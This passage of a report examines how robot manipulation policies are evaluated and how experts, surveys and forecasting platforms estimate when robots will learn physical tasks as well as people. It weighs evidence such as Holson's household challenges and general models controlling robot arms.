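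Most of these tests take place in simulation, where thousands of attempts are practical. In *STRONG-VLA* (2026), a real arm put a carrot in a bowl in all ten attempts, but failed all ten when the researchers added extra text before the instruction. After special training, it again succeeded every time. An effect this large is convincing even with ten attempts, but ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested one model on 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks and measured an average success rate of 80.03%. It ran each variant only once, so its results can't show whether the model would succeed at the same variant again.

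### Testing a policy in a learned world model

Ordinary simulators need someone to model every object, which is especially hard for cloth and liquids. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after a given movement. Engineers can use it to run a policy entirely in generated video. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the next images, and the policy responds to those.

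*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Google DeepMind by training the video generator Veo on robot recordings. The researchers checked it against more than 1,600 real attempts. In familiar conditions, it correctly ranked eight versions of a policy by success rate. For the best version, they then edited the starting images to change the background, add a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or replace the object the robot had to handle. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean they lie exactly on a rising straight line.

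The correlation of 0.86 comes from one policy under four kinds of change. With so few data points, the true relationship could be anything from nonexistent to almost perfect. The correct ranking of the eight versions and similar comparisons of five versions under the new conditions make a real relationship more likely. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted success rates are accurate. If a world model always predicted exactly half the true success rate, the correlation would be 1. The Veo system's predictions were too low, so engineers could use it to choose between policies but would need real attempts to estimate how often the chosen one fails.

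The attempts lasted only eight seconds, while a shirt can take 200, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated videos. People still had to judge whether each attempt succeeded. *WorldEval* (2025) used a language model to judge the videos instead, and it also reports a strong correlation with the results of more than 1,000 real trials. An automatic judge makes large tests easier to run but adds another source of error. If the judge or the videos are wrong even 1% of the time, no number of generated attempts can establish a failure rate of one in 10,000.

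World models may be more useful for finding dangers than for counting them. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards and looked for unsafe behaviour. In one, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The robot did the same things when the researchers recreated both scenes with real props. One confirmed example proves that a danger exists, but finding none in generated video is only weak evidence that the robot is safe.

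### What an update does to the evidence

Each of these tests measures one version of a policy, and companies keep changing their policies. Dyna's chief executive, Lindon Gao, told The Robot Report that the company's models "continuously improve with each customer deployment". In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a new flagship model, DYNA-2, trained on over a million hours of data. The napkin run measured DYNA-1, so it is only indirect evidence of what DYNA-2 can do.

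An update that helps on average can still make a robot worse at a particular skill, and neither the average nor tests run before the update would reveal this. In the Toyota study, fine-tuning improved the average success rate, but in one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 33.5% of the time, less often than either the single-task policy or the same model before fine-tuning. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position.

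Even retraining on the same data produces a somewhat different network. The Toyota team's intervals apply only to the networks it tested, and not to others that the same training could have produced. Estimating how much those networks vary would require training and testing many copies, which the team considered too expensive.

Engineers can keep some evidence almost unchanged after an update. They can reuse the test garments, starting positions and scoring rules, and add every failure they have found to the list of tests. What they have learned about homes, such as how often someone bumps into a camera, doesn't depend on the policy. Tests of the brakes and a formal proof about a safety filter remain valid if the update doesn't change those parts. Engineers can also keep using a world model, because it predicts the effects of movements regardless of which policy produces them. But its predictions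 may be worse if the new policy moves in ways that were rare in the world model's training data.

The old failure count is harder to reuse. Engineers could count each old attempt as a fraction of a new one, much as Zhao and colleagues give prior knowledge a weight in hours, but the old data don't show what fraction to use. If the old version folded 300 shirts without a failure and each counts as a fifth, those shirts count as 60 new attempts, and the new version must fold 240 without a failure to reach 300. A half or a hundredth would be just as arbitrary as a fifth, and the Toyota cup task shows how wrong the result could be if the fraction is too large.

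For small updates, a more principled method is to feed the images from old attempts into the new policy, using the same random noise, and check whether it outputs the same movements. If it does throughout an attempt, the outcome would have been the same. The new failure rate can therefore exceed the old one by at most the share of attempts in which the two policies differ. If the old policy fails 1% of the time and the new one differs in 2% of attempts, the new failure rate is at most 3%. This takes no robot time, but it is of little use after a major retraining, which slightly changes almost every movement.

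In most other cases, the new version needs its own test record, which takes less time to build when more robots share that version. A hundred robots that each fold a hundred garments a day need three days to complete 30,000 attempts. If the company updates them every night, no version will reach that number. If each robot instead learns separately in its own home, their records can't simply be added together, and a single robot would need 300 days without changing its policy.

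## How forecasts of human-level robot learning are made

Forecasters have estimated when robots will learn as well as people by polling experts, extrapolating from past progress and comparing computers with brains. Their dates range from before 2030 to after 2100, partly because they were predicting different events.

### What counts as human level

Matching people at learning physical tasks, with similar instruction and practice and similar reliability, has four parts:

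- speed of learning, or how much instruction and practice the robot needs for each new task
- range of tasks, or how many different things it can learn to do
- dexterity, or how fine and varied its movements are
- reliability, or how rarely it fails once it has learned

A new employee in a hotel laundry might watch a colleague fold two fitted sheets, practise for ten minutes, and learn to sew on buttons the next day. Current robots learn far more unevenly. Amin and colleagues' laundry robot needed 1,200 practice attempts before it reliably folded shirts with the collar facing up, while a person would probably need one reminder.

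The definition counts only the instruction and practice for the new task. It excludes the years the employee spent learning to use their hands and the thousands of hours of demonstrations in the robot's earlier training. A company has to collect those demonstrations only once and can then use them for every robot.

Few forecasts cover all four parts, and many add other conditions, such as a low price. We therefore have to check what each forecast's date refers to before comparing it with another.

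### When robots can do it and when people have them

Robots may be able to do most manual work years before most people have one. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, another report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how fast factories could build robots if robots suddenly became so useful that money was no obstacle.

Companies made an estimated 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Some parts are also scarce, including reducers, the precision gears that make a joint turn more slowly than its motor but with more force. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid needs about six, so there are enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, but only if no other machines use them.

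Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 10 million a year, making a billion would take a century. Output would probably keep growing, especially if robots helped to build robots, which the estimate leaves out. Even so, mass use would probably come several years after robots had the capability.

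Public statements often confuse the date when robots will be capable enough with the date when they will be widely used. CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream?* reports that Chinese industry figures at a March 2026 conference expected a "ChatGPT moment" for humanoid robots in two to ten years. The article describes this moment as a breakthrough to mass adoption, but the two speakers who gave dates talked mainly about training data, which limits what robots can do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warns against assuming that adoption will happen on its own, because making something work at scale is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

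### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times with nearly identical questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the answers of 352 researchers surveyed in 2016, who had all published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two later surveys, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 15% of those it reached took part.

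The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents answered a similar question about the full automation of labour (FAOL), which exists once machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone uses the machines.

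The researchers turn the answers into a single date in three steps:

1. Each respondent gives three points. Half of them say in how many years they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The others estimate the chance that it will happen within certain numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50.
2. A computer fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve shows the probability F(t) that the event has happened after t years.
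3. The researchers average everyone's probabilities for each year. The combined median is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The curve is a gamma distribution:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) keeps the probability from exceeding 100%. If k is 1, the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ), which describes an event that is equally likely in every year until it happens.

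Suppose three researchers have curves of this simple kind, with medians of 10, 20 and 100 years. After 23 years, their probabilities are about 80%, 55% and 15%, which average 50%, so the combined median is 23 years. If the third researcher says "never" instead, the combined median is 29 years, when the probabilities are 87%, 63% and 0%. The change to "never" delays the combined median by only six years, but it would make an average of the three dates meaningless.

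The table shows the combined forecasts.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2019, another team surveyed machine-learning researchers, who gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). So the forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but it then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

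Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents who named years for given probabilities put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) differ even more, by 69 years, although a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

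In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that the two forecasts may differ because respondents think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. If so, the 2047 forecast is mostly about software, and the forecast for robots is closer to 2116.

The survey data give some reason to doubt that worries about physical work are the main reason for the late date. Respondents to the FAOL question also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science, healthcare, management, and the arts and media. Healthcare involves a lot of manual work, but neither building nor cleaning was in the top five. If physical work were the main worry, we would expect more respondents to name trades such as plumbing.

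Neither question closely matches human-level robot learning. Both cover a much wider range of tasks, since machines would have to do mathematics and management as well as laundry, all better and more cheaply than people. The questions also don't directly address how fast machines learn, so a machine that needed a million attempts to master each task would count as HLMI if it ended up better and cheaper than a person.

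The 2016 survey included a question that separates skill from speed of learning. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The respondents thought it would take another 17.6 years before a program could beat the best players after playing only as many games as those players had. If robotics develops in the same way, robots may do a job as well as people long before they can learn it as quickly.

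### Laundry, LEGO and house wiring

The AI Impacts surveys also cover narrower tasks, including a few physical ones. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to, so the forecast date may come before anyone has built such a machine.

One task is to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". In 2016, thirty researchers estimated when robots would be able to do this, and their combined median was 5.6 years, or around the start of 2022. In 2023, the combined forecast was still less than ten years away. The 2016 forecast was probably too early, because even in late 2025, Amin and colleagues' robot could take 200 seconds to fold a shirt, much longer than a shop assistant needs.

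Among respondents who named years for given probabilities, the typical laundry forecast moved by only 0.7 years between 2022 and 2023, which could easily be chance, while the typical HLMI forecast moved by 12.5 years. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so respondents may have changed their minds about AI because of software rather than robots. This evidence is fairly weak, because the laundry forecast was only a few years away and could not have moved 12 years closer. The forecast for another physical task, in which a two-legged robot beats the fastest human runners over five kilometres, also moved about 3.5 years closer.

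The laundry question covers reliability, speed and some dexterity, but it concerns a single task and sets no limit on how long the robot can practise. The same is true of the question about assembling any LEGO set from its instructions. Respondents in 2016 expected robots to do this within 8.4 years, which meant late 2024.

A question from 2023 comes closer to human-level learning. A robot has to install the electrical wiring in a new house, given a one-sentence description of the job and the same information a person would get. The work needs dexterity and reliability, because a loose connection can start a fire. The combined median forecast was 17 years, or about 2040. However, the question covers only one trade, and the robot's training could include any amount of practice on other houses.

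### Roboticists, AI experts and the public

Most respondents to these surveys work on machine learning and may know little about motors and grippers. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, therefore also polled roboticists in early 2017. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* reports answers from 101 robotics experts, 200 AI experts and 548 readers of an article on the news site The Conversation. All three groups estimated when a computer might be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

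| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The respondents chose from options such as 2050, 2075 and "never", and Walsh interpolated between the dates to find each group's median. For example, if 40% of a group chose 2050 or earlier and 60% chose 2075 or earlier, the median would be halfway between, in 2062.

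The two groups of experts gave similar dates, while the readers expected the event more than twenty years earlier. The readers also judged more of 70 occupations to be at risk of automation within two decades, picking 36.5 on average, compared with 31 for AI experts and 29 for roboticists. The difference between the two expert groups could be due to chance.

This is some evidence that a survey of machine-learning researchers doesn't give very different results from a survey of roboticists. But Walsh asked about a computer that can do most professions, so the roboticists' date of 2065 is not a forecast of when robots will learn physical tasks as well as people. Walsh's standard was also easier to meet than that of the AI Impacts surveys, which require machines to beat people at every task, so the dates in his survey should be earlier. Yet his AI experts gave a median of 2061, and the comparable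 figure in the 2016 AI Impacts survey was 2057. Respondents may therefore be ignoring the exact definition and answering a vaguer question about when AI will be as good as people.

A survey about housework avoids some of this vagueness. In *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts from the UK and Japan to estimate how much machines could reduce the time people spend on 17 household tasks within ten years. The average estimate was 39%, and the estimates for individual tasks ranged from 21% for physical childcare to 59% for grocery shopping. These estimates are specific, but they are hard to translate into a date for human-level learning. A household can save a lot of shopping time by ordering online, without any robot, and a robot could do 39% of the ironing without being able to iron the difficult shirts.

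### Extrapolating from past progress

The economist Robin Hanson did not ask for dates at all. Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, most of which were 10% or less. If a field covers a fraction f of the way in twenty years and continues at the same speed, the remaining time in years is

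20 × (1 − f) / f

A specialist in natural language processing estimated 20%, which leaves 80 years. For robotics as a whole, one respondent estimated 5% in 2016, which leaves 380 years. For robotic grasping, the estimate in 2014 was less than 1%, which leaves more than 1,980 years. A household robot has to understand language, see and grasp, so it could not reach human level until the slowest of these fields did.

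The idea behind the method is sensible, because researchers know the history of their own subfield better than the future of AI. However, the robot results come from only two people, one in robotics and one in grasping, and both reported that progress was accelerating. The formula is very sensitive to acceleration. If the speed of progress doubles every twenty years, a field that covered 5% of the way to human level in the last twenty years needs another 68 years instead of 380, and one that covered 1% needs 113 instead of 1,980.

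The AI Impacts surveys include a similar question, about progress since the respondent began working in their area. In 2023, the median projection was that an area would reach human level in 19 years if progress did not accelerate, much sooner than the century or more implied by the answers Hanson collected. The 2023 respondents had typically worked in their area for only five years, which included a period of rapid progress, while Hanson asked about two decades. Grace and colleagues note that nobody knows what share of areas must reach human level before machines can do every task. The 19-year figure is at best a rough guide for robots, since most of the respondents worked on other things.

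### Panels and forecasting platforms

Unlike a single survey, a panel can show how the same people change their minds over time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes over 330 experts, such as computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. It also includes 60 superforecasters, who have made unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments on geopolitics.

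LEAP has covered robotics in one of its waves, but its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) leaves out physical work. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

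The "if so" means that the 2050 date assumes the event will happen, so the date for an overall 50% chance is later. An 80% chance that the event ever happens, times a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% around 2057. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

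None of these dates is a forecast of when robots will learn as well as people. An AI that meets the definition might design better robots, and human-level robot learning could follow soon after. Robots might also reach that level first, since a robot can learn chores such as folding a fitted sheet without being able to write contracts. The forecasts may be too late even for software. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

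Metaculus, an online platform that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, has more specific questions about robots. On 17 November 2025, 53 forecasters expected a reliable and general household robot in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. *When will there be a robot available for sale to the general public* (2024) is about a harder task, changing a baby's nappy safely and without help. Its 18 forecasters expected a robot that can do this in July 2041.

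Changing a nappy requires much greater reliability than folding clothes, as well as gentle handling of a wriggling baby. To count, the robot must also be on sale. A company might have a capable robot years before it dares to sell it, so the 2041 forecast is partly about safety rules and lawsuits.

Another Metaculus question is the one most closely related to how fast robots learn. Forecasters estimate the chance that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 by the end of 2029. Their combined estimate rose from 45% on 17 November 2025 to 74% on 21 July 2026, when 112 people had taken part. Their reasons for a high probability include progress in learning from video and the many robots that already cost less than $20,000. One reason they give for a lower probability is that robots still need teleoperation to learn complex tasks.

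A robot could meet this standard while falling far short of a person in all four parts, so the forecast doesn't imply a 74% chance of human-level robot learning by 2030. Under a generous reading of the question, a robot that watches a thousand videos and then wipes a table most of the time might qualify. The forecasters list uncertainty about the resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the event has happened, among the reasons for a higher probability.

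Another problem with small platforms is that people don't always update their forecasts. On the same day in November 2025, the forecast for a robot that builds with LEGO as well as a kindergartner was March 2027, but the range around it began in April 2025, more than six months in the past.

### Extrapolating from computer hardware

In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated when computers would be as powerful as brains. He started with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood fairly well how it detects edges and motion. A computer needed about a billion instructions per second to do the same. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that a computer would need about 100 trillion instructions per second to match the whole brain.

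Moravec then expected four generations of robots, each with about thirty times the computing power of the one before:

| Expected around | Comparable brain | Instructions per second | What the robots could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | 3 billion | Carry out many different programmed chores |
| 2020 | Mouse | 100 billion | Learn from rewards and penalties |
| 2030 | Monkey | 3 trillion | Rehearse tasks in a simulation of the world |
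| 2040 | Human | 100 trillion | Reason |

A thirtyfold increase in computing power per decade means doubling about every two years, which was a reasonable extrapolation from the past. The less well-supported assumption is that robots become as capable as an animal once their computers are as powerful as its brain. A single chip in a data centre can already do more than 100 trillion simple calculations per second, and a robot can use such chips over a network, but no robot learns physical tasks as well as a person. Either the brain does far more computing than Moravec estimated, or computing power is no longer the main thing that robots lack.

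Later forecasters have built more elaborate models of this kind for AI in general, not specifically for robots that learn with their hands. Grace and colleagues cite a median of 2052 for "biological anchors", which compares the computing needed to train an AI with the computing done by brains and evolution. A model based on simulating a whole human brain gives 2064, and others give dates after 2100. As with the surveys, these dates depend heavily on the method.

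## The case that robots will learn at human level within a decade

Many people who build robots expect to need far less time to reach human-level AI than the surveys suggest, which is mostly twenty years or more. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gives 2030 as his median forecast for when robots will run households entirely on their own.

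### The forecasters and what they sell

Levine thinks a "self-improvement flywheel" will get robots to human-level learning. Once robots are good enough to work for customers, their work produces data, and the data improve the next model. In an early example, laundry data from Weave halved the interventions a later model needed. Physical Intelligence also reports that a robot from its partner Ultra packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

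In a more recent interview, described in 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), Levine argues that robots' bodies have matured before their brains. Engineers used to struggle to control the body, but the hard part now is teaching the robot to make its own decisions. A model trained on a lot of real robot data should gain a basic understanding of the physical world, which would help it absorb knowledge from other sources. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Levine's colleagues Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg similarly expect larger models and more varied data to produce general ability in robots, as they did in language and vision.

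Some forecasts are even earlier. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself, according to Hindustan Times. Wang Xiaogang, co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime and chairman of Daxiao Robotics, said in March 2026 that a "ChatGPT moment" for humanoid robots could come in as little as two years. CNA reports that he thinks this requires far more data, which simulation could help supply. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the humanoid maker Unitree, expects a breakthrough in two or three years, or in five to ten if things go badly. The chief executive of Boston Dynamics expects humanoids to enter homes in perhaps five to ten years, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

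Most of these people gain if customers and investors believe in early dates. Unitree and Boston Dynamics sell robots. Physical Intelligence doesn't, but its partners sell robots that run on its models, and since October 2026 other robot builders have been able to use the models through an online service. Sequoia Capital, which interviewed Hausman and Springenberg, has invested in their company. But the founders see results before anyone else does, so their financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence rather than to dismiss the forecasts.

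They also forecast different things. A robot could assemble copies of itself after a year of practice on that one product. Levine's forecast is the closest to human-level learning, because every home has its own appliances, furniture and habits, and a robot that runs a home without help would have to learn them. But even Levine's forecast sets no limit on how much practice the robot gets.

### Holson's household challenges

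Some of the best evidence for early dates comes from a challenge that no robot company designed. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* and demonstrated them himself. He focused on chores because he thought people cared more about them than about robots playing sports. To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut video of a general-purpose robot doing the task on its own, within ten times Holson's own time.

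Holson chose tasks that he thought the usual method could not handle. Teams then relied on imitation learning, with hundreds of demonstrations of a task that took 10 to 30 seconds. The teleoperators could not feel forces through the robot's wrists or control its fingers separately, and the robots were accurate only to about 1 to 3 centimetres. That was enough to fold a towel, but spreading peanut butter seemed to require a sense of force, and turning a sock inside out seemed to require a hand with many fingers.

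Holson expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within a month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. The original post gave a range of three to ten years for hanging up a dress shirt. The table shows who had completed each task when Holson set a second round in early 2026.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
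| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: nobody |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
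| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange: nobody within the rules |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence published all its results on 22 December 2025, about three months after the challenge began. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks. Those 11 include peeling an orange, which the company doesn't count because its robot used a metal tool and the rules forbade tools.

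The robots had simple pincer grippers and no force sensors, but the cameras on their wrists were close enough to show how things bend. When a robot spreads peanut butter, for example, its camera can show the knife flexing and the bread squashing, and the policy can learn from many demonstrations how hard to press. Holson had expected several of the tasks to need better hardware and later admitted being wrong.

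Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the results to the robot's earlier training. The internet contains little about how to move one's arm when cleaning a pan, because people do it without being able to put it into words. A robot has to learn such things from physical data, but once it has learned enough varied skills, each new one should require much less data. The company fine-tuned its existing model on under nine hours of new data for most tasks. For comparison, it also fine-tuned a model that had been trained on images and text but never on robot data. This model succeeded at none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average, compared with 72% for the robot model.

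The robot model finished a task only 52% of the time. At that rate, a robot that has to make a sandwich and then wash a pan would manage both only 27% of the time, assuming the two outcomes are independent. The rules of the challenge hid this problem because they required only one good video. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. However, the company did not use reinforcement learning on these tasks, and that method had raised its laundry robot's success rate on T-shirts and shorts to over 90%.

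Nine hours of data is also a lot by human standards. If each demonstration takes 30 seconds, that is more than 1,000 demonstrations, while a person who has never seen a dog poop bag might need one or two. The challenge is strong evidence of progress in dexterity and range, but much weaker evidence that robots will soon learn as quickly or work as reliably as people.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks at least six, mainly because a demonstration of useful work in a home came much sooner than he expected. Counting from early 2026, his earliest date is 2032, which is still later than Levine's median. He notes that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he did not take a paid ride in one until 2024. He also warns that a skill may fail when the table, lighting or sock changes, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times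 as much data.

The second round, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, is much harder. It includes catching a thrown egg, separating a yolk using the shell, sorting a hand of cards and putting a cover on a duvet. Holson compares current robots to a three-year-old with a computer's patience.

### What general AI models add

Physical Intelligence's comparison suggested that general knowledge was of little use without robot training. Less than a year later, a general AI model controlled a robot arm without fine-tuning on robot data.

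Robotics researchers had been using language models for several years, at first only as planners. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, which Google released in 2022. Its language model could plan the steps for cleaning up a spill, such as getting a rag and then going to the spill, but other software had to move the arm. Holson considered planning the easy part, because in making tea, picking up the teapot and filling it is harder than knowing the order of the steps.

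In 2023, Google trained a model called RT-2 to output the movements as well. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers told the robot to move a can of Coke to Taylor Swift. The robot's training contained nothing about Swift, but the model had learned from the internet what she looked like. The robot moved the can towards her photo. Hausman, who worked on RT-2, says this was when the approach "clicked". But robots need to respond quickly, so companies have mostly built on small models. The largest in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while the largest language models probably have trillions. The small models know less about the world and are worse at planning.

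OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model, on 3 September 2026. An OpenAI employee connected it to a robot arm with a brush and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The arm costs about $150, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Astra planned the strokes and checked its progress through a camera, and the fifth version was very good. Astra determines where the gripper should go, and conventional software calculates the joint angles.

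Robocurve, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's model Fable 5 put a block into a bowl in 5% of attempts, while Astra did so in 95%. *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time in one of Nvidia's simulations, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised robot model on the leaderboard. Astra's advantage was even larger on tasks that involve memory, such as counting. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%), compared with 60.8% for the best trained robot policy on that leaderboard.

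General models may also help with speed of learning, where robots are furthest behind people. A researcher at Carnegie Mellon University gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and Astra got a robot arm to do it on its first try. In August 2026, the start-ups Generalist and Skild had shown specialised models that could also copy a task from one human demonstration. These results don't show how often the robots succeed, but this kind of learning resembles how a new employee learns by watching a colleague.

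Gajewski argues from these two developments that by the time a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous movements, AI that can plan and combine them will already exist. Robotics companies would have to solve only dexterity and reliability, because the much larger effort to improve general AI would supply the rest.

Astra is weak at dexterous tasks, though. It put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, Astra briefly had the highest score of any model. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that it excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number but struggled with precise ones. If the benchmark had included a few more tasks that required precision, another model might have ranked first.

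Astra is also too slow for most physical work. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team used it to control a simulated robot's walking for 30 seconds. This took 250 requests to the model of about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The simulation kept pausing to wait for the model, but a real robot would have fallen over. One remedy is to have Astra choose the targets and a small, fast model carry out the movements. When the Galbot Team tried this, it used about 45% fewer tokens (the units of text that the model processes) than direct control.

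These problems may shrink quickly. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes how Robocurve let Astra send several commands at once instead of waiting after each one. The median time for standing three bottles upright fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost of each attempt fell from $164 to $13. On the article's simulated humanoid benchmark, the original Astra scored 46.1 out of 100. Less than three months after it came out, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. But none of the nine models tested got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials.

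In November 2026, OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group, on the grounds that general models now work for robots. It was also under pressure to cut costs, so the decision is only modest evidence. OpenAI too has a financial interest in the outcome, because it has invested in Physical Intelligence and is developing its own humanoid, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to show publicly in 2027.

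### AI that does the research

Robots could also reach human level because AI takes over the research needed to get them there. This argument works even if today's robots are clumsy, and it has five steps:

1. AI becomes so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.
2. AI becomes so good at AI research that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
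3. These AI researchers build systems that beat top human experts at virtually all tasks that don't require a body.
4. Such systems do the research in robotics, inventing better training methods, simulators and hands.
5. Robots then learn physical tasks as well as people.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines the first milestone in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that the second will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give the third a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their main evidence is a report by the evaluator METR, from which they calculate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its former rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance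 of such a large speedup by November at less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues don't give a date for the last two steps, which concern robots. Others also think the dates they do give are slightly too early. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of reaching the second milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But the argument allows for delays. If AI could do all white-collar work by 2030, it would still have six years to improve robots before the decade ended in 2036.

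The main objection is that physical trials run in real time. A faster researcher can write a training program in a minute instead of a week, but folding a shirt still takes the robot 200 seconds. Suppose that a share s of a project's time goes into physical trials and that AI makes everything else k times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

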